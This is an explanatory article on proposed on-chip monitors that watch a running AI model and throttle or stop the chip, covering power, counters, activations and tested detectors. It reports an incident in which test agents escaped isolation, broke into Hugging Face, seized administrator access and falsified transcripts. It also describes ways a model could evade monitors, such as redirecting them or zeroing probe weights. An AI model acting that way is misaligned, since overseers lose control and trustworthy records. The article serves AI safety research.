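# On-chip monitoring of AI behaviour as a trigger for throttling or shutdown

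## What hardware-level monitoring is and why it is proposed

On-chip monitoring of AI behaviour is a proposed safeguard against AI systems that act harmfully or against the wishes of the people running them. A small classifier, built into the chip that runs an AI model or placed beside it, labels what the model is doing while it computes. If the classifier raises an alarm, circuits slow the chip down or stop it. Neither the model nor any software it controls can access those circuits. Engineers have built or simulated several of the parts, but no known chip combines them into a working system.

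Heavy industry already uses similar automatic shutdowns. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the safety systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process under hazardous conditions. Instruments can measure a refinery's hazards, such as pressure and temperature. Much of the difficulty with on-chip monitoring comes from the lack of an instrument that measures whether a language model is misbehaving.

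### How a language model runs on a chip

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to run the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The accelerator turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 of them in Meta's Llama-3-70B), and runs it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by matrices of learned weights, mixes in information from the other tokens and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

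Language model inference has two phases. During prefill, the accelerator reads the input, processing many tokens at once in large matrix multiplications that keep its arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces the output token by token, and each step involves little arithmetic relative to the amount of data fetched from memory. The same model therefore loads the chip differently in each phase, which matters both for measuring what the model does and for slowing it down.

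A classifier takes in data and returns a label or a score. AI companies already use classifiers to filter the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Other classifiers read the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes behavioural monitoring, which covers outputs, from mechanistic monitoring, which covers internals. A monitor on the chip could in principle do mechanistic monitoring, because the activations pass through the chip's memory and arithmetic units.

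### Software a model can reach and circuits it cannot

Any program with enough privilege can change other software. An administrator can edit a configuration file, stop a monitoring process or replace a driver. An AI agent, a model that issues commands to a computer and acts on the results, often has some of these privileges because its work requires them.

A circuit is a physical arrangement of transistors that the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip. Programs can influence the circuit only through interfaces its designers provide, such as a writable register. Without such an interface, no program on the machine can switch the circuit off, whatever its privileges.

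Placing a monitor on the chip does not by itself make it secure. Nvidia's H100 GPU already contains performance counters, hardware registers that tally operations, memory accesses and power consumption. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them the weakest option against a determined adversary. They were designed for debugging, and firmware, the low-level software that operates a device, can access them.

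### The case for enforcement below software

A group of computer architects at Princeton University argues for moving enforcement into circuits. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and Wentzlaff, 2026) starts from the weaknesses of the safeguards that developers use now.

Filters and alignment training constrain what a model says but leave its capabilities intact, and users have repeatedly found prompts that get around them. Permissions are stronger because they limit which files and commands an agent can use. But classical access control assumes that an accountable human starts every process and that authorising the human therefore makes the process legitimate. This assumption fails for an agent, whose aims may differ from those of the honest person who launched it. The agent also needs broad permissions to be useful, and it could misuse them.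 Ma and Forzani call this an insider threat. The agent runs in the same software stack as its constraints and may eventually subvert them, for instance by modifying its own configuration or behaving differently when it detects supervision.

Proponents of hardware-level monitoring conclude that enforcement should sit below every layer the model can reach. Processors already protect some secrets in hardware. Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone, for example, isolate sensitive code and data from the rest of the system's software.

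The Princeton group also wants the response to be gradual. Permissions and kill switches are all-or-nothing, but evidence about a model's intent is rarely that clear-cut. A full shutdown would also stop every other job on the chip. Throttling is a middle option that cuts the hardware resources available to a workload. A throttled model must either take longer to do the same work, which gives the operator time to investigate, or be replaced by a smaller, weaker model. The group tested this only in simulation, where the deepest cuts reduced performance by up to 80%.

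Ma and Forzani consider an adversary that can run code, rewrite its own low-level routines and interact with the operating system, and that may have a human accomplice with physical access to the chip. They assume that neither can alter the on-chip hardware. It follows almost by definition from this assumption that software cannot turn the throttle off.

Building a filter into the chip deals with attempts to disable it, but does not guarantee that it will catch harmful material while it is running. Jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safety training, mostly work by getting past filters, not by disabling them. A model that cannot rewrite an on-chip classifier still produces the numbers that the classifier reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitors in general as imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack, which would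 apply to on-chip monitors too.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A recent incident shows the kind of event that such a monitor is meant for. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in July 2026, agents meant to be offline got onto the internet, broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents on a shared message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

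Those facts fit the insider-threat argument well. The agents were running on behalf of their own developer, they raised their own access to administrator level, and some tampered with the records that a reviewer would later read.

However, the incident is better evidence for running monitors everywhere than for running them in hardware. According to the same reports, OpenAI already had software monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations, so no agent had to defeat them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, since the company improved the monitors with hindsight from the investigation. Still, an always-on circuit would have been hard to leave out of a test environment.

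OpenAI's first security alert that led to the discovery of the incident came on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown, so chip designers are not the only people who want an automatic trigger.

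### How this differs from compute governance

Most proposals for building safeguards into AI hardware belong to compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips it needs. They concern who holds the chips, where the chips are and how much computation they perform. US export controls restrict sales of powerful chips to certain countries. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training.

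Some of this checking could move onto the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that would report how much computation a training run used, which accelerators their owner had wired together, or which country a chip was in. It also describes offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence.

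Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. The table lists the five he classes as monitoring.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | Feasibility according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | What hardware a customer used, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Whether a job is AI training | Deployable now with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
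| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips, and for what stated purpose | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs large, sustained workloads | Deployable now for coarse detection; near-term for picking out AI |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires research and development |

Workload classification is the closest technique to behavioural monitoring, because it applies a classifier to signals such as power draw and memory bandwidth. Such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. However, they only distinguish training from other computing, and a model that is deceiving its operator may have much the same power draw as one that is not.

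The Hugging Face intrusion would have passed every check in the table, because a known American company was using its own models for a legitimate purpose. Ma and Forzani argue more generally that compute governance is aimed at people who are not authorised to have the chip, so it offers little protection when the threat is the model itself. Export controls do not constrain a frontier model that its owner is entitled to run.

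The boundary is not perfectly sharp. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss verifying what data or training techniques a developer used, and letting outside auditors test a model without access to its weights. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a chip design proposal, raises the possibility of licences that cover only particular models or approved workloads. Such schemes would assess a model or a job as a whole, whereas an on-chip behavioural monitor would have to assess a single stretch of computation as it runs.

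On-chip monitoring of AI behaviour would probably not arrive any sooner than on-chip metering, which only has to count operations and still lacks a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### Two routes to a trigger

The throttle needs a trigger, but Ma and Forzani treat detecting misaligned behaviour as a separate research problem and do not build a detector. Their throttle would work with any detection method, as long as the path carrying the trigger is as well protected as the throttle itself. They sketch two possibilities.

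One route is to classify the model's behaviour on the chip. The whole process then stays in hardware and exposes no external interface, so there is no message for an attacker to intercept. The Princeton group says that this route "relies on advances in AI interpretability", the study of what a network's internal computations mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, but does not test, an example of what those advances might allow. A network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activations at each token as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and a second AI model inspects how those features lead to the next token. If the second model finds an undesired mechanism, the system pauses decoding, records the mechanism and calls for human review.

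A classifier sealed into the chip is hard to keep current. Developers replace their models far more often than data centres replace their chips, and a classifier fitted to one model's activations may be of little use on the next. Updating it requires access that the design was supposed to prevent.

The other route is a signal from a trusted authority outside the chip. The authority signs its command with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which can only verify signatures. Ma and Forzani expect this check to account for most of the trigger's delay, because the throttle itself switches in a single clock cycle. The external route does not depend on interpretability, and the authority can act on any evidence, including a phone call from the victim of an attack.

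A signed shutdown command still depends on somebody noticing the problem, and it has to cross networks and host computers that the model or a human accomplice may control. The signature prevents forgery but does not stop an adversary from blocking the command. With an off-switch that halts the chip unless permission to run is renewed, blocking the renewal would shut the chip down, but an outside party would have standing power over the owner's hardware.

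### What exists today

The components are at very different stages of development. Activation probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations, already run in software with little overhead. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a probe sharing the main model's computation adds about 4 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate safety classifiers.

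Hardware detectors also exist, but their designers built them to catch faults. *BARE-AI* (2026) adds monitoring circuits to an accelerator to catch attacks that flip bits. *TERMon* (2026) runs on a reprogrammable chip and catches corrupted weights but largely misses inputs crafted to fool the model. Its monitoring core needs only 3,733 of the chip's small logic blocks, which suggests how far current on-chip detectors are from a second AI model that interprets the first. The throttle exists in simulation, and the embedded off-switch is a design proposal.

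Nvidia's Sentry, introduced in September 2026, comes closest to an integrated system. It runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles data traffic. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), one of Nvidia's data-centre designs puts this processor on the path between an agent and its AI model. If an agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it, which NVIDIA (2026) says takes milliseconds. Sentry is also meant to keep working after an agent has compromised the host computer, the property the Princeton group wants from hardware.

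Sentry differs from the on-chip proposal in what it monitors and what it cuts off. According to Hardwareluxx's German report *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry is not part of the GPU. It checks communication between agents, models and outside services against rules set by the operator, and can also use AI models to flag deviations. It responds by blocking access or breaking the connection, not by throttling the accelerator. Hardwareluxx adds that reliable detection of unwanted behaviour remains an open question.

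NVIDIA describes a related product, DOCA Argus, as a threat detector that also runs on BlueField processors and reads selected parts of the host computer's memory directly, without relying on software installed there. This shows that a separate processor can inspect a machine without depending on its operating system. However, Argus reads the host's memory, and a model's activations are normally stored in the accelerator's own memory.

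## What a chip can see of a running model

An AI accelerator produces many measurable signals while it runs a model, from the chip's total electric current to individual activations. The coarse signals are the easiest to collect and show what sort of job the chip is doing. Signs of deception or malicious intent are more likely to appear in the activations, which are much harder to locate and interpret.

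### Power and network traffic

A chip draws more current when more of its transistors switch, so different computations leave different patterns in its power supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by the optimiser update, the step that changes a model's weights. This step mostly moves data and does little arithmetic, so the power briefly dips.

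In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of probe to check whether a chip did only the work its operator had declared. The detector learned from recordings of permitted work (idling, prefill and decode) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the detector flagged prefill too, so the current also shows which phase of inference is under way. The tests covered one small model on one GPU, and Kimpson did not test an operator who tailors a disguise to evade the detector.

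An agent that secretly trained a new model on chips reserved for inference would probably be detectable from the chips' power draw. Training is hard to hide partly because the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. Power draw probably would not reveal that an agent was writing malware instead of a spreadsheet formula, because the chip generates both with the same sequence of matrix multiplications. Clock speed adds little information, since the chip adjusts it mainly in response to load and temperature.

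Traffic between chips can carry more information, depending on how the operator divides the model. Chips that share the work of each layer exchange activations. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), separate groups of chips that each run a full copy of the model need to exchange little more than tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and adds that taps on the internal network could directly capture the arrays of numbers used in the computation.

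Internal taps would have to handle a lot of data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of links between individual chips at terabytes per second and of links between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second. Even at the slower speed, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or analyse it as it arrives. Operators may also encrypt the traffic, and a model small enough to fit on one chip doesn't need to send its activations over the network.

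### Counters and instructions

Performance counters show in more detail what happens inside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including utilisation, memory use, power draw and temperature. Sampling them once a second was enough to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

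Finer counters can help narrow down which model is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which uses 24 counters to tell families of inference workloads apart with 87–93% accuracy. But WAVE reads them through a debugging tool that adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A circuit wired directly to the counters might avoid that slowdown, but it would still record only totals. Two requests of the same length can produce nearly identical totals even if one is for help with a crime.

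Counter readings are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this is normally the operator's own software, which could invent figures or replay those from a permitted job. An AI agent with administrator access could presumably do the same. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explore timing and memory measurements that do not depend on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters. These indicate whether and how someone is using a GPU, but not what a model intends.

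The instruction stream shows which operations the chip performs. An accelerator receives its work as kernels, small programs that each perform an operation such as a matrix multiplication. A log of kernels could reveal a model's rough architecture and whether it is training. The log would be compact, at 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator according to a rough estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). However, Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to verify from the kernels and other logged data that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared. An accelerator viewed in isolation may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplication.

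Most of these instructions are the same whatever the text is about. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they send each token through a few of many sub-networks, chosen according to the token and its context. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from these choices. A monitor that logged only the choices could therefore recover some of the text, although reading it directly would usually be simpler.

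### Memory and activations

The accelerator keeps a model's weights and much of its working data in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips inside the same package. A monitor with access to this memory could identify the model by comparing its weights with a reference copy. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking snapshots of memory at random moments and securely storing a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The developer would later have to produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one snapshot to the next.

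Not every activation passes through this memory. To save time, programmers often fuse several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results in small memories next to the arithmetic units. A monitor that watched only the main memory would miss those results.

Activations, which probes use, are the most detailed signal and come closest to showing how the model is processing a particular piece of text. But a vector of 8,192 numbers has no obvious meaning, so someone has to find out which patterns go with which behaviour.

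### How much data a monitor would have to read

The volume of activations is modest by a chip's standards. Take the 8,192-value vectors of Llama-3-70B, stored at 2 bytes per value:

8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB per token per layer

If the hardware processes 10,000 tokens a second, the output of one layer comes to:

16,384 bytes × 10,000 = about 164 MB per second

An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, according to Petrie and Aarne. Reading one layer's output would use roughly 1/18,000 of that bandwidth. Reading the outputs of all 80 layers would take about 13 GB per second, or 0.4%. The chip's connection to the rest of the machine is much slower, at 128 GB per second, but it could still carry all 80 outputs using about a tenth of its capacity.

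Storing the data would be harder, because one layer at this rate produces about 14 terabytes a day. The monitor would have to score most vectors as they appear and then discard them.

The timing is also tight. Suppose 200 users share the 10,000 tokens a second equally, so each receives 50. The model then runs 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each pass and 250 microseconds for each of the 80 layers. Inference software often overwrites one layer's output with the next, so the monitor may have only a fraction of a millisecond to read the right block of memory.

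### Numbers without labels

Finding the right 16 KB is a larger problem than bandwidth. The hardware treats memory as a long row of bytes, and nothing in them marks a block as the output of layer 40 for one user's request.

The monitor first needs to identify the loaded model to apply the right classifier. It also needs the address of each layer's output. The inference software assigns these addresses, and they can change with a software update or a different configuration.

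A monitor also needs the number format, because the same 16 bits can represent 1.0 in bfloat16, a format common in AI, and 1.875 in standard half precision. Compressed models often use 8 or 4 bits per value with a separate scaling factor, and a monitor without that factor cannot recover the original values.

Inference software also batches requests to keep the chip busy, stacking vectors from many users as the rows of one matrix. When one request finishes, another can take its place, so row 17 may belong to a different user a moment later. A monitor that did not track these changes could attribute one user's activity to another or treat fragments of two conversations as one.

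Finally, one vector may be spread over several chips. At 2 bytes per weight, Llama-3-70B needs about 140 GB, more than the 80 GB on a standard H100, so it must be split across at least two of them. Depending on how the software divides the work, each chip may hold a slice of a vector or a partial sum that must be added to those on other chips to give the full result. A probe that computes a weighted sum could handle either case, since each chip could compute its own subtotal and pass on a single number. But the monitors would then need a protected way to exchange those numbers.

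### Attesting to the loaded model

Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is running, could supply many of the missing labels. Petrie and Aarne describe systems under development in which security keys from the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a further key signs any code or data loaded later. A behavioural monitor could build on this by having the hardware hash the model's weights as they load, look up the hash in a list of approved models and select the classifier fitted to that model. The signed record of the inference software and its settings would show the number format and how the model is split across chips.

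Other labels, such as which request occupies which row, change while the model runs, so the inference software would have to declare them continuously. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which the operator declares which memory locations will hold the weights and data, and trusted system software checks this by analysing the code or the data in use. In one of Petrie and Aarne's schemes, developers declare each operation, possibly with the dimensions and number format of its inputs and outputs. A separate processor then recomputes a random portion of the results to catch false declarations.

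These checks matter because a model might be able to tamper with the inference software. An agent with administrator access could restart the software with changes that point the monitor at a harmless block of memory. Attestation would reveal the changes, but Petrie and Aarne note that signed records, while making a workload hard to misreport, don't stop anyone from running different software. For a monitor to be reliable, the chip would also have to refuse to run software that is not on the approved list.

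The list would need constant maintenance, because any change to the weights changes the hash. Every fine-tuned or compressed version of a model would need its own entry, and possibly its own classifier.

### Four places for the classifier

A classifier could be a fixed circuit in the accelerator or run in an isolated partition of the same GPU. Two published proposals suggest other locations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design that seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small secure processor that checks how the chip is used. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a second die, or piece of silicon, on the AI chip.

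| Location | What it could read | How it could change | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuit | Any signal the designers wire to it, including activations that never reach main memory | Only with a new chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Guarantee processor | Everything entering or leaving the chip, and some of its internal state | Signed firmware updates | The makers of the processor and enclosure, and whoever signs the updates |
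| Stacked second die | Activity, power and heat in each region of the chip, and the model's inputs and outputs | Learning on the device, with help from the cloud | The makers of both dies, and whoever controls the data it learns from |
| Isolated partition of the GPU | Whatever memory the GPU's maker allows it to share | Ordinary software updates | The GPU's maker, and whoever administers the partitions |

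A fixed circuit most closely matches Ma and Forzani's idea of classifying behaviour entirely in hardware. It could sit next to the arithmetic units, but its designers would have to decide which signals to connect before seeing the models the chip would run.

FlexHEG's guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. This position suits flexHEG's main purpose, verifying claims such as how much computation a developer used for training. It is less suited to behavioural monitoring. The activations of a model that fits inside the enclosure never leave it, so the processor would also need to read the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia supports such access for other companies' devices, but that its encrypted computing mode blocked it as of April 2025.

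A guarantee processor could be part of the main chip, replace the network card, or use the 10 to 40 small processors that Nvidia reportedly already puts on each GPU. Reusing Nvidia's processors would be quick, but outsiders would find it hard to audit a proprietary design. For a purpose-built version, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result. Ansari adds that it is still an open question how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

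3D Guard-Layer is meant for edge devices, such as cars and drones, that run AI locally. Vertical connections link the second die to sensors in the chip beneath, and the second die also runs "shadow" models that can take over if an attack compromises the main model. Kurshan and colleagues expect some attacks to cause unusual activity in one region, for example when a malicious instruction hidden in an image overloads the part of the chip that handles images. This approach makes the most sense on chips where each region has a fixed job, whereas a GPU spreads the work of a single layer over many cores. The proposal includes no detection results. Kurshan and colleagues estimate that the extra die would add between 3.75% and almost 60% to manufacturing costs, with the largest percentage increases for the cheapest devices. Heat would also be a problem in data centres, where a single Nvidia B200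 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

A partition of the same GPU would have the most computing power and could even run a second language model. Operators can already divide Nvidia's data-centre GPUs into partitions, each with its own share of memory and computing power. Petrie and Aarne raise the similar possibility of a language model that runs on the hardware it monitors and reviews logs of the chip's activity. Partitions exist to prevent one user from reading another's data, so the monitor would need a special exception that lets it read the main model's memory without letting the main model read its own. An administrator of the host computer can also normally rearrange the partitions, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident gained administrator access to a research cluster.

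### Fixed and updatable monitors

A fixed classifier is safe from malicious updates, but it would be several years out of date by the time most chips had it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. They cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

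One compromise is to make the circuit permanent but allow changes to the numbers it uses. A simple probe for one layer of Llama-3-70B needs a weight for each of the 8,192 values, plus a threshold, which comes to about 16 KB. An update path that accepts only a table of this size gives an attacker far fewer options than one that accepts new code. It still needs protection, because an attacker could disable the probe by loading a table of zeros.

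Guarantee processors would accept only updates with enough valid signatures, for example from three out of five named parties. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes to parameters within a set range could require fewer signatures than a change to the whole system. Petrie and colleagues also raise the option of compulsory updates, perhaps every three months. The processor would block the chip if it did not receive one. This would keep the monitors current, but under a three-out-of-five rule any three parties could stop every chip by refusing to sign.

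Kurshan and colleagues would go further and let the second die keep learning new patterns of attack. Kimpson's experiments show how this could go wrong, although the detector in them looked for hidden training rather than misbehaviour. Its alarm threshold came from 340 recorded windows of permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training to that set raised the threshold so far that the detector missed every window of one disguised training run. The detector raised no extra false alarms and still flagged almost all undisguised training, so a routine test would not have exposed the problem. A monitor that keeps learning while in use would therefore need protection for its training data as well as its code.

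## On-chip detectors tested so far

Engineers have tested several detectors meant to run on or beside an AI chip. All of them look for interference with the computation, such as an altered input or corrupted weights, rather than harmful behaviour by an intact model. The tests still show how much a small circuit can detect and roughly what resources it would need.

### Unfamiliar neuron patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) tested an early monitor for unfamiliar activity inside image-recognition networks, with self-driving cars in mind. For every training image that the network classified correctly, they recorded which neurons in a late layer were active. The monitor raised a warning whenever a new image produced a pattern not on record. The researchers could make it less sensitive by letting it accept patterns that differed from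 a recorded one by a few neurons.

The monitor was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When it required an exact match, it flagged 7.66% of images, and the network had misclassified 10.7% of those. When it tolerated two mismatched neurons, it flagged 0.6% of images, and the network had misclassified 31.66% of those. The looser match made warnings more reliable but missed more errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so the exact match caught about 69% of its errors and the looser match about 16%.

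The monitor ran in software, and its method of storing patterns becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. It also detected only new patterns, which don't necessarily indicate a problem. Even with the looser match, the network had classified about two-thirds of the flagged images correctly.

### SAMURAI

Later detectors worked closer to the hardware. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) uses a voltage sensor to look for signs of an attack in a chip's power supply while a model runs. In *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (2025), Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia proposed SAMURAI, a design that takes measurements and runs the classifier inside the accelerator.

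SAMURAI's counters record how each layer of a network behaves while it processes an input. They count arithmetic operations, as ordinary performance counters can, but they also summarise the activations. One summary is sparsity, the share of a layer's activations that equal zero. Another is entropy, which measures how evenly the activations spread over the range of possible values:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

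Here pₖ is the share of activations in the k-th interval of the range. Entropy is low when most activations fall in a few intervals. A small machine-learning model on the chip then classifies the whole trace as normal or suspicious.

Rahaman and colleagues tested SAMURAI with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that will make a network misclassify it. They used three image-recognition networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet) and standard sets of small images. They claim a detection accuracy of up to 97%. Monitoring took 3.9% to 20.7% of the total running time, so in the worst case a run took about 26% longer than it would have without monitoring.

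The 97% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. If half the test images were clean, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. The group also emulated the counters in software, and did not work out a chip layout or test the detector against attackers who knew about it.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) later tested SAMURAI-style counters against a different kind of attack, a subtle manipulation of the software that runs a model. The detector did no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 48%, and its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, was 0.492.

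### How BARE-AI works

*BARE-AI*, by a team that again includes Rahaman and Bhunia, uses similar counters to detect bit flips in a model's weights. An attacker can cause such flips by, for example, electrically disturbing nearby memory cells. A few flips can ruin a model. In one case the team cites, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

Before deployment, the operator runs the clean model on sample inputs and records what its activations normally look like. Once the model is in use, the counters reduce each layer's activations to nine statistics.

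| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average activation |
| Variance | How widely the activations spread around the mean |
| Sparsity | The share of activations close to zero |
| Entropy | How evenly the activations spread over the range of values |
| Energy | The sum of the squared activations |
| Skewness | Whether the distribution leans to one side |
| Kurtosis | How much of the distribution lies in extreme values |
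| Cosine drift | How far the activations point away from the stored clean profile |
| Spectral shift | How much the frequency pattern of the activations has changed |

The system rescales each statistic using its mean and standard deviation in the clean runs, so that a deviation in one layer is comparable with a deviation in another. It then sets the boundary for an anomaly at

τ = μ + 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean model's signature. If clean results followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would land above this boundary by chance, so the rule has some false alarms built in. A classifier called PULSE combines the statistics from all the layers and decides whether someone has tampered with the model.

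After an alarm, PULSE can halt the affected part of the chip and notify an overseer. BARE-AI can also repair the model. It finds the layers whose statistics have shifted most and resets their most extreme weights to the layer's average. The team tested the repair but not the halt. The repair raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to its original 75.3%. It raised the accuracy of the language model Llama-3.2-1B only from 22% to 27%, far below its original 67.3%.

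### What BARE-AI detected

The team tested several types of bit flip on image and language models. They did not report the false-alarm rates that are missing from the table.

| Test | Detection accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 random flips, image models | 91.3–97.4% | 2.9–4.2% |
| 100 targeted or 1,000 random flips, image models | 92.8–93.4% | 3.6–3.9% |
| Flips in exponent bits | 95–98% | 2–3% |
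| Flips in the sign bit | 90–93% | 5% |
| Flips in mantissa bits | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Adaptive attacks, image models | 93.8–94.3% | – |
| Language models | 74–95% | – |

In a separate comparison of three image models, the detector's average accuracy was between 91% and 93%, and its lowest single result was 88%. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points when the team trained the detector on one type of bit-flip attack and tested it on another.

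The results differ between bits because of how computers store numbers. A floating-point weight has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. A flip in the exponent can make a weight enormous, which produces activations that are easy to spot. A flip in the mantissa changes the weight only slightly. BARE-AI missed 15–20% of attacks that flipped mantissa bits, and it raised several times as many false alarms on them as on exponent flips. Missing a mantissa flip may do little harm, because the model still behaves almost as before, but a behavioural monitor would have to detect this kind of subtle statistical difference.

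The detector did worst on BERT-Large, an older language model, where it caught 74% of attacks. The attack had cut that model's accuracy from 91% to 1.25%, which a user would notice without any monitor. The other two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, have roughly a billion parameters or fewer. They are far smaller than Llama-3-70B, which is itself smaller than frontier models.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker chose which bits to flip and which inputs to supply to keep the monitored statistics close to normal. BARE-AI still detected at least 93.8% of these attacks on the two image models tested, ResNet-18 and ViT-B. These tests were more demanding than any of the SAMURAI tests. However, the attacker still had to break the model, which tends to disturb its activations. A model can misbehave on its own without being broken, so it may not produce the same disturbance.

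### Why a real chip might do worse

BARE-AI's accuracy figures and its hardware overhead figures are for two different detectors. To measure accuracy, the team ran a software version on an Nvidia GPU, using program code in place of the counters. In this version, PULSE combined the votes of three classifiers, two built from many decision trees and one a neural network designed for sequences.

The team also designed a much smaller neural network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, and used chip-design software to estimate its size in a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. The team plans to train this network to imitate the larger combination but gives no accuracy figure for it, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

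Some of the measurements may also be unavailable in live use. In the team's ranking, loss and mean squared error were among the features that helped most with detection. Loss measures how far a model's output is from the correct answer, which is known for a test set but not for a user's request. Loss is also not among the nine statistics that the counters are supposed to collect. A diagram of how the team trains PULSE also lists gradient norms, which a chip normally computes only during training. The detector might work without these features, but the published results do not show how much accuracy it would lose.

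The cost estimates look low: under 4% extra area, under 3% extra energy and about 10% extra running time. With only 20 counters, the extra time falls to 6.3%, at a detection accuracy of 93.6%. But the team calculated the area percentages against a chip that does not exist. They started from Eyeriss, a research accelerator for edge devices that measures 12.25 square millimetres in a 65-nanometre process, and shrank it on paper:

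12.25 mm² × (28 ÷ 65)² ≈ 2.27 mm²

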